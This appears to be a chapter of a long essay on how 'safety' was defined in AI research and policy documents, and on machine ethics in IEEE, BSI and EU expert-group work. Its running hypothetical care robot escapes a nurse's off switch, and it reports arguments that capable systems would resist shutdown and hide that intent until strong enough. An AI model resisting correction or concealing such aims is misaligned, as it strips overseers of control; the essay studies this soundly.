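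Their discussion of side effects still bears on shutdown. One remedy they considered was to subtract points when a machine changes its environment. The simplest version penalises any difference from the starting state, and they pointed out that a machine scored this way would also resist changes made by people. Suppose a care robot has ten doses left to give, worth one point each, and a nurse reaches for its off switch. With no penalty, the robot gains 10 points by rolling out of her reach. If a flipped switch counts as a change and costs 5 points, it gains 15, so the penalty increases its incentive to avoid shutdown.

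A better version compares the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. The nurse would have switched it off, so escaping now counts as a change and loses the robot points. If that penalty is more than 10, the robot does best by staying put. Someone still has to choose the size of the penalty and define "doing nothing", which Amodei and colleagues admitted is hard, since a robot that stops suddenly while carrying a heavy box is not really being passive.

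### Three safety clauses

Google's third AI principle, published in 2018, was "Be built and tested for safety". The company promised "strong safety and security practices to avoid unintended results that create risks of harm", and said it would test some systems in constrained environments and monitor them after release. The principle covers security explicitly and validity through the phrase "unintended results". It has testing instead of verification, although testing shows only how a system behaved in the cases somebody tried, while a proof covers every case that fits its assumptions. Control appears in the next principle, on accountability, where Google promised "appropriate human direction and control".

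Google also promised to follow best practices in "AI safety research". *Concrete Problems* had six authors, three of whom worked at Google Brain, so a reader could reasonably take the phrase to mean research on accidents. A reader who counted Russell's work on off switches as safety research could take it to cover much more.

One of the seven requirements in the European Commission's 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* is "Technical robustness and safety". PANELFIT, a European project on the ethics and law of digital technology, lists its four parts as resilience to attack, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. Resilience to attack is security. Accuracy and reliability and reproducibility come closest to verification, because they are about whether a system does its job correctly every time. Validity has to fit under "general safety". The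 fallback plan covers some of control, since it is needed only when something has gone wrong, but most of control belongs to a separate requirement, "Human agency and oversight", under which a person may approve each decision, supervise the system as it runs, or keep overall command of it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019, and G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from them that June. The OECD's principle on "robustness, security and safety" has since changed. The 2024 text opens by requiring systems to "function appropriately" in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions. Misuse and adverse conditions include much of security. "Appropriately" can cover validity, because a system can follow its specification and still behave inappropriately. In 2019 the principle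 also dealt with traceability and risk management, according to *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation*. The passage on overriding or shutting down a system was added later.

Google's staff and the Commission's experts asked for human control, but they treated it as a matter of good procedure, specifying who should supervise the system and when. Such supervision works only if the machine doesn't prevent it, and the long-term half of the 2015 paper was about machines that might resist human control.

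### What the inventories counted as safety

Researchers who surveyed AI ethics principles mostly kept safety apart from human control. Jessica Fjeld and her colleagues had a theme for safety and security, meaning that systems perform as intended and resist outside attempts to compromise them. They found it in 81% of their documents and treated human control of technology as a different theme. Hagendorff counted "safety, cybersecurity" in 16 of his 22 guidelines and, separately, human oversight, control and auditing in 12.

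Jobin and colleagues used a wider category, non-maleficence, which covered safety and security along with harm, precaution, and bodily or mental integrity. When drafters specified a harm, it was usually discrimination, a violation of privacy or bodily harm. The team cites eight documents for bodily harm and seven for each of the other two. A guideline could therefore count under non-maleficence even if it said nothing about how a system behaves when it fails.

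Zeng and colleagues kept more of the 2015 meaning than the others. Their keywords for safety included "verification", "validation", "controllability" and "human control", and they treated security as a separate topic. But the list also included "test", so a document could easily qualify as covering safety. They also concluded that many AI companies had not taken safety seriously.

The same rule could thus fall into different categories. One example would be "Every care robot must stay under human control, so that a nurse can switch it off." Zeng's team would have counted this as safety, Fjeld's as human control and Hagendorff as oversight. Jobin's team might have chosen non-maleficence or autonomy, depending on the reason the drafter gave.

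### A robot that meets its specification

A hypothetical care robot has three design requirements: offer every dose on time, never touch the patient, and send her data only to her doctor. It has met all three for a year. One evening the patient is exhausted, and a nurse tries to switch the robot off until morning. Although it has not malfunctioned or been hacked, the robot rolls away because it would miss the 10 p.m. dose if it were off.

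| Meaning of "safety" or "robustness" | Does the robot fail? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (2015) | No | It meets every written requirement |
| Validity (2015) | Yes | The designers left out a requirement that mattered |
| Security (2015) | No | No unauthorised person has manipulated it |
| Control (2015) | Yes | The nurse cannot correct the designers' mistake |
| Accident, as Amodei and colleagues defined it | Yes, if the patient comes to harm | The designers had something else in mind |
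| Google's safety principle | Probably | The escape is an "unintended result", though someone must show that it risks harm |
| European Commission's robustness and safety requirement | Not clearly | It is accurate, reliable and secure; a fallback plan may exist, but the nurse can't use it |
| Safety as Fjeld's team defined it | Depends on whose intention counts | It performs as its designers specified, but not as they would have wished |

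The robot would fail the two European requirements taken together, because it plainly fails on human oversight. An inspector who checked only the requirement with "safety" in its title could pass it.

### Did the narrow meaning help?

The narrow meaning of safety helped researchers because they could run experiments on it, though they had much less to test in 2015 than they did later. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simple simulated environments, includes a task in which a program must reach a place without making changes to its surroundings that it cannot undo. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes this test and inverse reward design, a method that avoids side effects to some degree by having the program treat its stated goal as incomplete.

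The narrow meaning is also easier to enforce. An inspector can measure how often a robot offers the wrong dose, but in 2019 had no agreed way to measure whether a far more capable successor would let a nurse switch it off. Hagendorff listed safety and robustness among the values that are easiest to express mathematically and that developers therefore tend to put into practice. He meant this partly as criticism, because he thought drafters favoured problems with technical solutions and tended to neglect the wider setting in which people use a system.

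*Concrete Problems* is open to a similar objection. It sorts accidents by the step at which the design went wrong, which makes it easy to overlook a clinic that buys a care robot and cuts its night staff. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems to real cases and looks for aspects of those cases that such frameworks do not adequately address.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side, defended Bostrom's argument that, like the robot that rolls away, a much more capable system would resist being turned off, but would hide this until it was strong enough to succeed. If they are right, the narrow meaning of safety hid a concern, because a system could wrongly pass tests for it by performing as intended for as long as people were able to correct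 it.

The inventories could mislead readers too. The finding that 81% of guidelines deal with safety doesn't show how many drafters had considered a machine that evades correction, yet readers would naturally assume from it that the drafters had covered the subject well. Amodei and colleagues had told their readers what they were leaving out and why, but companies that promised "safety" in a short list of principles did not.

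I would not put all the blame on the word, though.

The Asilomar principles and OpenAI's charter use "safety" for both present and future systems, and they explicitly discuss superintelligence or AGI. The narrow meaning of "safety" made it harder to notice when other documents left out that subject, but it didn't prevent drafters from raising it.

### How the wider meaning returned

Some researchers had never given up the wider meaning. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* defines AI safety as a field concerned with the long-term risks of creating AGI and names *Concrete Problems* as its landmark paper, though Amodei and colleagues wrote that paper partly to show that nobody needed to invoke such risks. In 2024 Häggström described AI safety as mainly the study of what happens once AI can rival humanity for control.

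The OECD's members revised their principles on 3 May 2024. The safety principle now calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour" (OECD 2024). The care robot clearly fails this test, whatever its reason for rolling away. The revision restores the 2015 question about control almost exactly and puts it under safety. It is less clear evidence that governments had accepted Bostrom's argument, because the OECD mentioned generative AI, disinformation, privacy and bias in its own account of the revision, and a government worried only about a faulty chatbot would also want to be able to turn it off.

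The European Union went further in 2025, with a voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with its law on general-purpose AI models. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to assess four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control includes people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. In 2019, the Commission's experts had put human oversight and technical safety under separate headings.

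The United Kingdom and the United States also announced AI safety institutes to test advanced models, around the time of an international AI safety summit in November 2023. Some of the staff came from the research tradition that had produced the narrow meaning of "safety". Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, advised on an international scientific review for the UK government before joining the American institute.

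The British and American governments then dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The 2015 paper had used "security" to mean protecting an AI system from tampering, but in the institute's new name it mostly means protecting people from misuse of AI by others, although the staff have continued to study loss of control. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

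## What did machine ethicists achieve in standards bodies?

A technical standard is easier to check than a promise that AI will be safe, because it sets out what a product must do, or how people must design it, in enough detail for a buyer to put in a contract. In 2016 machine ethicists were working on standards at the British Standards Institution and the IEEE. They got a chapter on moral machines into the IEEE's main text on AI ethics, and it stayed there through every revision. But the standards that engineers can now buy and follow are mostly about how designers should act.

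### Two committees at the IEEE

The IEEE has over 400,000 members in more than 160 countries, and its standards association is responsible for Wi-Fi. One roboticist, evidently Winfield, wrote in Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) that the IEEE's international reach was part of its appeal, since most earlier work on robot ethics had been national. He co-chaired a committee of the Global Initiative on AI ethics, which the IEEE launched that year. According to the IEEE, the initiative's main outputs were proposals for standards and a long document that volunteers revised in public.

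IEEE released the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* on 13 December 2016. Over a hundred people contributed, and the public had until the following March to comment. Each of eight committees wrote a chapter as a series of "issues", with a background note and "candidate recommendations" for each.

The committee on embedding values into autonomous systems had 25 members. Rossi, who had won a 2015 grant to put ethical constraints into machines, chaired it with AJung Moon, an engineer and co-founder of the Open Roboethics initiative, which asks the public what robots should do. Wallach, Winfield and Dignum were members, as were several people concerned with AI's long-term future, including Tallinn, Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre, and Malo Bourgon, chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

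Bourgon also co-chaired the six-member committee on the safety of AGI and superintelligence, and was the only person on both committees. His co-chair was Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, who had organised half of the 2016 AAAI workshop. The other members were Selman, Yampolskiy, Carrick Flynn of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. Bryson, who thought people should avoid building moral machines at all, worked on two other committees.

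### How to give a machine a community's norms

The embedding committee focused on norms instead of values because its members did not expect anyone to build a program with a part that corresponds to a value such as respect. A norm is an instruction to act in a certain way in a certain context, so engineers can write it into a program. The committee assumed that a machine with a community's whole network of norms would also reflect the community's values.

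**Identifying the norms** comes first. Laws are written down, but people express other norms through behaviour, language and customs, and those norms differ between families and nations. Norms also depend on the job, so a self-driving car and a care robot in the same town need different ones. The committee concluded that a universal set was unrealistic and asked researchers to document the norms that particular communities hold for particular tasks. On one hospital ward, for example, they might learn that nurses accept a patient's first refusal of medicine, come back within the hour, and tell the doctor only after a second refusal.

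The Andersons had taken their accepted answers from a book on medical ethics because they wanted their robot to do what was right. The IEEE's committee wanted robots to do what a particular community expects. Those expectations are easier to find out, and using them avoids having to choose an ethical theory. But a community's expectations can be wrong, and the committee gave little advice for that case.

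Norms can also conflict, a problem the committee called "moral overload". It recommended following the priorities that larger groups of stakeholders share, even against the wishes of the designer, manufacturer or client, and recording the reasons. If 14 of the 20 patients on a ward want the robot to tell a nurse about every refused pill and six do not, the rule favours the 14. But a right to refuse medicine in private gives patients little protection if a majority can override it.

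The committee had two partial answers. It asked designers to pay special attention to the interests of vulnerable and under-represented people. It also suggested that a machine could ask its users questions and adjust to them, so each of the six could have a robot that keeps quiet. The ward would have no shared norm, though it may not need one. The committee's suggested reading includes a poll by Moon's group on whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink, in which the result depended on who owned the robot.

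Implementing the norms is the hardest step, and the chapter offers the least help with it. The committee admitted that it was unclear how engineers should build norms into a system. It described Wallach and Allen's top-down and bottom-up designs, and its recommendation begins "Research on this front should be encouraged." Its main reason was the one machine ethicists usually gave, that autonomous systems will meet situations their designers cannot anticipate.

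The committee also listed "machine ethics", "value alignment", "safe AI" and "friendly AI" among the names for this field of research, thereby treating the two older traditions as one. They overlap in practice, as Rossi's grant showed, but their aims differ. A care robot that followed every norm of its ward would be a success for machine ethics. Yudkowsky wanted a system whose goals stay good while it rewrites itself, and knowing the ward's norms would not guarantee that.

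**Evaluating the result** means testing the machine with people from the community, before release and for as long as it is in use. The committee wanted the machine's norms to be compatible with people's rather than identical, because people expect different things of machines. They might expect a robot to destroy itself to save someone, which they would not normally demand of a nurse. Patients on the imaginary ward may like a nurse to sit on the bed and coax them, but hate it when a robot does. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Bertram Malle, a psychologist on the committee, and his colleagues reported that people expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person to save several.

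The proposed measures of success include people's approval of the machine and their trust in it. The committee itself gave reason to be wary of these measures, citing research on emergency evacuations in which people trusted a robot too much and warning that people tend to trust technology beyond its capabilities. Patients might give high marks to a robot that is pleasant but wrong. To keep trust at the right level, the committee wanted machines to explain what they are about to do and why, and to tell the user when they become less certain.

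The committee also wanted outsiders to be able to check whether a machine follows human norms, but there was no agreed method for certifying this. It suggested a recorder like an aircraft's black box, and pointed to Winfield's "consequence engine", which simulates the results of a robot's possible next actions before choosing one, so that an investigator can see why the robot chose it. Its boldest recommendation was for regulators to work with users and developers to define a minimum level of value alignment that a machine must meet before deployment. No regulator could have done this in 2016 because, as the committee had explained, nobody knew how to measure value alignment.

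### What the AGI committee asked for

The AGI committee's chapter was half as long, at seven pages, and more definite. Its members cited Bostrom and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro for the claim that very capable systems will tend by default to gather resources and protect themselves. They asked AI research teams to work on five things: the problems in *Concrete Problems* and similar papers, tools for understanding a system's reasoning, secure places to test dangerous systems, systems that fail gracefully, and corrigibility. They said a corrigible system would ideally help its operators if shutting it down or modifying it is difficult.

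The committee argued that teams should start early because safety is hard to add later, and it used the C programming language as an example. The designers of C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, partly to save memory. A program that copies text without checking its length can then write past the space set aside for it, and attackers have long exploited this weakness. In 2016 it was still among the most common and damaging kinds of software vulnerability. The committee thought a careless early choice about how to build an AI system could be just as hard to reverse. The analogy supports taking care, but AI developers in 2016 had less to go on than the designers of C, who knew roughly what a computer program was, because nobody yet knew what an AGI would look like.

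The committee also defined "safe by design" more strictly than most people would, excluding any system that has strong incentives to manipulate its operators and only lacks the means. If engineers took the wheels off the care robot that rolled away from the nurse, it could no longer escape the off switch. But it would still score higher if it escaped, and a later model with wheels could do so. The committee wanted teams to use physical limits, alarms and monitors only as a backup.

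Several recommendations were for institutions:

- Organisations that build very capable systems should set up review boards of impartial experts, who would look again if a system greatly outperformed expectations, improved itself rapidly or resisted correction.
- Researchers who think their own laboratory is ignoring good safety practice should be able to tell the wider research community without fear of retribution.
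- Laboratories should share safety research openly, but weigh the risks before publishing other results.

The IEEE's committee usually said who should act, but the participants at Asilomar, a month later, left this open for their longer-term principles. Both groups adopted Bostrom's norm that superintelligence should benefit everyone and follow widely shared ethics, and the IEEE's committee called this norm the "common good principle". The embedding committee used the same phrase for a different idea, which it took from a 1992 essay on the common good as a way to rank stakeholders' priorities. Bourgon was on both committees, but they do not seem to have compared drafts closely.

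The 2016 draft was in Hagendorff's sample and has seven pages on the subject, so the number of his 22 guidelines that discuss AGI or superintelligence rises from at least four to at least five, or 23%. The AGI committee also noted that researchers might one day have to consider the moral weight of AI systems themselves, but only in a single clause, so Hagendorff's claim that no guideline discussed machine consciousness is still mostly right.

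### What the 2019 edition left out

The second draft, which IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* dates to December 2017, had both chapters. The first full edition, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* of 2019, has only one.

| | Draft, 2016 | Draft, 2017 | First edition, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding values | Chapter of 14 pages | Chapter | Chapter of 29 pages |
| Safety of AGI and superintelligence | Chapter of 7 pages | Chapter | None |
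| Autonomous weapons | Chapter of 12 pages | Chapter | None |
| AGI committee | Six members | Continued | Still listed, with the same chairs |

In the acknowledgements, the editors thanked the committees on AGI, on weapons, and on virtual and augmented reality, whose chapters they could not include "for timing reasons." They added that the IEEE might publish the three chapters after reviewing and accepting them.

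The editors may have meant what they wrote, because they also left out the reality chapter, which was hardly controversial. But the AGI chapter had existed since 2016 and had appeared in two public drafts by 2019, so a shortage of time is an odd explanation unless the review was unusually slow or contentious. The acknowledgements do not settle the question. Either way, AGI kept its committee but lost its place in the edition that most people would cite, so it had lost ground on the test of mention and stayed level on the test of mandate.

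The embedding committee, now under Rossi and Malle, doubled the length of its chapter and worded its opening idea more cautiously. In 2016 the members wrote about machines that enter human communities as "autonomous agents". The 2019 summary calls them "quasi-autonomous agents" but keeps the requirement that people expect them to follow the community's norms.

The chapter had limited influence on the rest of the book. None of the eight general principles in the 2019 edition, which include human rights, transparency, accountability and competence, requires a machine to weigh moral considerations. The summary on law recommends that governments and companies identify decisions that should never be left to a machine. Jobin's team coded only the general principles, so their totals did not reflect the chapter, which was the longest treatment of machine ethics in any of the wave's best-known documents.

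### Ethical harm as a hazard

In April 2016, before the IEEE's first draft, the British Standards Institution published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design and use of robots. Winfield was in the group that drafted it, and the guide adopts several of the British research councils' principles, including the rule that humans, not robots, are responsible agents.

Engineers who assess physical safety look for hazards, such as a joint that could trap a finger. They estimate how often people are exposed and how badly someone could be hurt, reduce the risk if it is too high, and check that the change worked. BS 8611 applies this procedure to ethics. It defines an *ethical harm* as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being, and an *ethical hazard* as a possible source of such harm. It lists 20 hazards in four groups (societal, application, commercial and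 financial, and environmental), with advice on reducing each risk and checking the result. The societal hazards include deception, loss of trust, invasion of privacy and addiction.

Deception shows how it works. Suppose a care robot has a warm voice and asks a patient every morning how she slept. She comes to believe that it cares about her and will keep her confidences, so she admits that she has been hiding her pills. The robot reports this to her doctor. She feels betrayed and stops talking to the staff as well. An engineer following the guide would go through these steps:

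1. **Name the hazard.** The robot's voice and manner could mislead patients about what it is.
2. **Estimate the risk.** All 20 patients on the ward hear the voice every day. Perhaps three are lonely or confused enough to be taken in, and for them the harm could be serious.
3. **Reduce it.** The designers give the robot a plainer voice, and have it remind patients that it is a machine and passes on what they tell it about their medicine.
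4. **Check.** They ask patients, after a week, what they think the robot does with their answers. If some still believe that it keeps secrets, the designers go back to the third step.

The robot does no ethical reasoning in this procedure, so it is an implicit agent in Moor's sense. The method suits manufacturers because they already have staff who assess hazards, and it makes them think about non-physical harms.

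BS 8611 works less well when reducing one risk increases another. If a robot e-mails the doctor every time a patient refuses medication, patients lose privacy. If it waits for three refusals, somebody may become ill. Even after assessing each hazard properly, engineers have to decide how much privacy is worth how much health, and psychological harm has no unit that would let them add the two up. The Andersons gave this problem to their robot, whereas BS 8611 leaves it to the design team. BS 8611 is also guidance, so a manufacturer cannot get a certificate for following it.

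### The IEEE 7000 series

By December 2016 the IEEE had approved three standards projects that grew out of the initiative, and more followed in 2017. A project has a P before its number until the IEEE publishes it as a standard. These are the ones closest to the two traditions, with the two others from the original three:

| Number | Subject | Outcome | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7000 | Ethical concerns in system design | Published, 2021 | Gives design teams a process for finding out what people value and turning it into requirements |
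| 7001 | Transparency | Published, 2021 | Sets levels of explanation that a system can meet |
| 7002 | Data privacy | Published, 2022 | Gives organisations a process for protecting personal data |
| 7007 | Ethically driven robots | Published, 2021 | Defines terms such as "norm" formally enough for machines to use |
| P7008 | Nudging | No standard by the end of 2024 | Was to cover suggestions and manipulation by machines |
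| 7009 | Fail-safe design | Published, 2024 | Covers mechanisms that limit harm when a system fails |

Winfield chaired the group that wrote the transparency standard. The group divided the people who need explanations into users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. It defined levels of transparency for each, from 0 (no transparency) to 5. At level 1 a user gets something like a manual, at level 3 she can ask the robot why it did what it just did, and at level 4 she can ask what it would do in a situation she describes. A robot at level 4 could answer the question about forgotten medicine that Winfield had wanted patients to be able to ask.

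This is probably the clearest practical success any machine ethicist had in standards work. An inspector can test it by pressing the button. But a robot can reach level 4 without any moral reasoning, and a robot that weighs duties, as the Andersons' did, could score 0 if it had no way to explain its actions.

The standard closest to machine ethics is 7007. Edson Prestes, a Brazilian roboticist from the embedding committee, led the work on it. The standard is an ontology, a set of concepts and the relations between them in a form that software can process. Robots from different makers could use it to share the same definitions of an obligation or a violation. That helps with the embedding committee's second step, but it does not specify what a robot's obligations are.

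The nudging project was to cover overt and hidden attempts by machines to influence what people do or feel. It would have mattered most for care robots, which often try to get someone to take a pill. Bostrom's side had more to gain from the fail-safe standard, but that standard helps engineers plan for a system that breaks down or loses power, not for a working robot that rolls away from a nurse. The AGI committee had asked for graceful failure and corrigibility as separate goals, and the standard is mainly about graceful failure.

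### What practitioners thought they had gained

Machine ethicists had gained recognition from engineers. In March 2019 the IEEE's main journal, *Proceedings of the IEEE*, devoted an issue to machine ethics. Winfield edited it with Katina Michael, Jeremy Pitt and Vanessa Evers, who had also been on the embedding committee. The subtitle of their overview, "The Design and Governance of Ethical AI and Autonomous Systems", gives governance and design equal weight. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) takes its short history of the field from Winfield. It also distinguishes machines designed to avoid unethical outcomes from machines that reason about ethics, but counts building either kind as work on ethical machines. By that broad definition BS 8611 is a success for machine ethics, though it is a lesser achievement by the definition of Moor, who thought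 it too little to settle for implicit agents.

The work also brought people from the two traditions together. Winfield and Yampolskiy, one from each of the IEEE's committees, co-wrote *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) with a group that included philosophers and engineers. The paper discusses how to specify and verify ethical behaviour in a way that future laws could require, and what to do about people who deliberately build unethical machines.

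The methods had advanced less. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) surveyed the systems researchers had built and found no consensus on which ethical theory suits a given field of use, or which technique best implements a given theory. Researchers were testing their systems on moral dilemmas, and objective validation was still an open problem. He suggested that developing ethics for one domain at a time might be a stepping stone, which is close to what the embedding committee had proposed four years earlier.

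His findings help to explain why the published standards don't test whether a robot's ethical decisions are right. A standards body needs a test that two inspectors can run with the same result. Inspectors can check whether a robot explains its last action, or whether a company assessed the hazard of deception, but nobody had given them a way to check whether a robot was right to tell the doctor.

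## How did government expert groups treat machine morality and superintelligence?

Several members of the IEEE committee that wrote about moral machines went on to advise the European Union. Francesca Rossi, who had chaired the committee and by then worked for IBM, joined the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. Virginia Dignum and Jaan Tallinn joined too. The Commission gave the group nine months to write ethics guidelines. Its members argued about AGI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of their last meeting before agreeing on one paragraph and a footnote.

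### Who was in the European group

The Commission chose 52 people from 28 countries. In slides for a panel at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019), a German philosopher in the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. By his count, only four were philosophers. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted lobbying associations with the companies and got 26, half the group.

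Machine ethics and robot ethics were well represented. Besides Rossi and Dignum, the group included Raja Chatila, the French roboticist who chaired the IEEE initiative, and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology in Vienna. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, also a member, had argued with J. W. Sanders in 2004 that a program without a mind can still be a moral agent. In their view, people can hold such a program accountable, for instance by modifying or deleting it, without holding it responsible. Aimee van Wynsberghe, another member, took nearly the opposite position. She and Robbins had just published a case against building moral machines.

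At least two people, Tallinn and Metzinger, argued for attention to long-term risk. Metzinger was most worried about machines that might suffer, but he also knew the literature on superintelligence and cited Bostrom and two colleagues in his *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*.

The easiest influence to trace has little to do with either tradition. The group's first draft had five principles: do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair and operate transparently. The group took them from a paper that Floridi, Dignum, Rossi and Chatila had written with nine others for the AI4People project. The paper condensed six earlier sets of principles, including Asilomar's. It included Asilomar's warning against assuming limits on future AI under "do no harm", as "capability caution". The expert group adopted "do no harm" but left out that warning.

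### The draft of December 2018

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. The section on critical concerns covered identifying people without consent, AI that passes for human, citizen scoring, autonomous weapons and, last, "Potential longer-term concerns". The group said that this last subsection had been "highly controversial" among its members and that they had not reached agreement on it.

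Their argument there was short. Existing AI works in one domain at a time and needs people to specify its targets. Further ahead, some developments may be very improbable but could do very great harm, so society should keep them in view and spend money on reducing the uncertainty. The members gave three examples and explained each in a footnote:

- **Artificial consciousness** means AI that has subjective experience. The members noted that nobody had a widely accepted theory of consciousness, that conscious machines might suffer in large numbers or need rights, and that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan were openly trying to build one.
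- An **artificial moral agent**, in their definition, reaches moral judgements by itself and acts on them by itself. They thought such a machine would make it harder to keep responsibility with humans, and could threaten people's autonomy.
- **Self-improving AGI** could lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built them in carefully, because nothing would guarantee that the goals stayed the same from one generation of the system to the next.

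The members' reasoning about probability is shaky. They also called these possibilities "black swans", which they defined as events so rare that nobody can compute their probability. It is hard to call a probability very low if nobody can compute it.

Machine ethicists had offered moral reasoning as a way to make machines behave better, but in its footnote on moral agents the expert group treated the ability itself as a danger. The members added that no current system had it. Whether that was true depends on what they meant by "self-generated" judgements. The robot Nao followed a rule drawn from experts' answers. If that disqualifies Nao, it is hard to think of a machine that would qualify, since every machine gets its principles from its designers or its training.

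In a different footnote, on human oversight, the members treated machine morality as ordinary engineering. They sorted AI systems into five levels of autonomy. At the third, designers can model ethical behaviour with a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. At the fourth, a machine might follow a model based on duties, roughly what the Andersons had built. The fifth requires full moral judgement. The members saw an obstacle there because they thought the logics involved were undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle every question posed in them. They concluded that such machines would need some form of legal framework and international conventions. The obstacle is less serious than it sounds, because many modal logics, the family that includes logics of obligation, are decidable, and people make moral judgements without any such procedure.

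So within three pages the members described moral machines as a distant threat and as a design option.

### One paragraph and a footnote

Anyone could comment on the draft for six weeks, and more than 500 people did. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, wrote in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the comments on AGI and moral agents were as divided as the group itself. She said most members accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks but disagreed about whether AGI and moral agents were among them.

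Some of the strongest opposition apparently came from academics. Klöver and Fanta reported that Dignum and Floridi had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the document. This is a single press report, and Smuha did not mention any threat. But it fits her remark that members' disagreements on the most controversial points, including AGI, often did not follow the lines between industry, universities and civil society. Dignum and Floridi had both worked on the ethics of artificial agents, so their reported objection can't have come from unfamiliarity with the subject.

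In the April 2019 version, the members kept the heading on longer-term concerns but cut the text to one paragraph. They still mentioned black swans, but now asked for regular assessments instead of investment in research. They also replaced the three explanatory footnotes with one, which lists AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence and "transformative AI" as examples that some people consider long-term concerns and "many others" consider unrealistic.

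The footnote openly reports the disagreement but leaves out most of the draft's discussion. It no longer explains what an artificial moral agent is or why one would be a problem. The list also groups together possibilities that are not equally remote. The draft warned that moral agents might lead people to stop taking responsibility for decisions, which could happen even with a modest machine in a hospital. In the final version, "unrealistic" applies to moral agents as much as to superintelligence, although the Andersons had put a moral principle into a robot nine years earlier.

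Metzinger wrote scathingly that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks", in a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. Klöver and Fanta reported that the section had disappeared completely. Both claims are too strong, since a paragraph remains. Metzinger's complaint that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks had been destroyed, which appears in Häggström's *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), is closer to the truth. Häggström had helped Metzinger prepare text that was left out of the final version, and shared his disappointment. Metzinger and Häggström still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.

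Hagendorff's sample of 22 documents included the final guidelines. If their one paragraph counts, at least six of the 22, or 27%, discuss AGI or superintelligence. The guidelines are the weakest of the six cases because they mention AGI itself only in the footnote.

### How the "red lines" went

Metzinger's other complaint concerned "red lines", uses of AI that Europe would rule out. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online shop Zalando, had the task of drafting some. They held several workshops, and their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

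According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed the group to remove the term from the entire document. The members replaced "red lines" and "non-negotiable" with "concerns" and "tensions". Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, as the person who made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

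Smuha's account is the closest thing to a reply. The group adopted its documents by consensus, so in her view no set of members could impose its opinion on the rest. Any member could also have refused to sign and published a dissent, but none did, including Metzinger. She is right that this makes it hard to say that industry alone wrote the guidelines. But a consensus rule makes it easier to keep something out than to add it, and company members could block a proposal by continuing to disagree as the deadline approached. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but companies and their associations held half the seats, so a simple majority could not have overruled them if they had voted together.

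The members kept a general version of the idea. They wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, people should not go ahead with the system "in that form". Metzinger acknowledged this in his slides. Without a list, though, the company that wants to sell a system decides whether it has reached such a case. With the care robot that lonely patients mistake for a confidante, an outsider could use a red line against covert AI to object that the robot hides what it is. Under the general rule, the manufacturer would weigh the deception against the medical benefit and write down its reasons.

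Other critics in the group had mostly legal concerns. Fanny Hidvegi, a member of the group, was policy manager at the digital rights group Access Now. Its statement, *Laying down the law on AI*, supported the guidelines' aims but called them only a first step. A later press article, *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, reports that Access Now had pushed for red lines and regulation, and that the Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data.

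Metzinger lost two separate disputes, one over red lines and one over long-term risk. None of the four red lines Klöver and Fanta list is about superintelligence, and only the one on weapons touches on whether a machine should make moral decisions. Industry pressure may explain why the red lines were dropped, but it explains the footnote less well, given who reportedly objected.

### Could a robot be a legal person?

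In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, which Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, had steered through. It asked the European Commission to consider several ways of compensating people harmed by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic person" under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots would have to pay for the damage they caused.

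An electronic person would not have needed a conscience. Supporters compared the status to that of a company, which can own money and be sued although it has no mind. They wanted it because when a robot that learns from experience injures somebody, the victim may be unable to show whether the maker, the trainer or the owner was at fault. If the robot itself were liable, the victim would not have to prove which of them was to blame.

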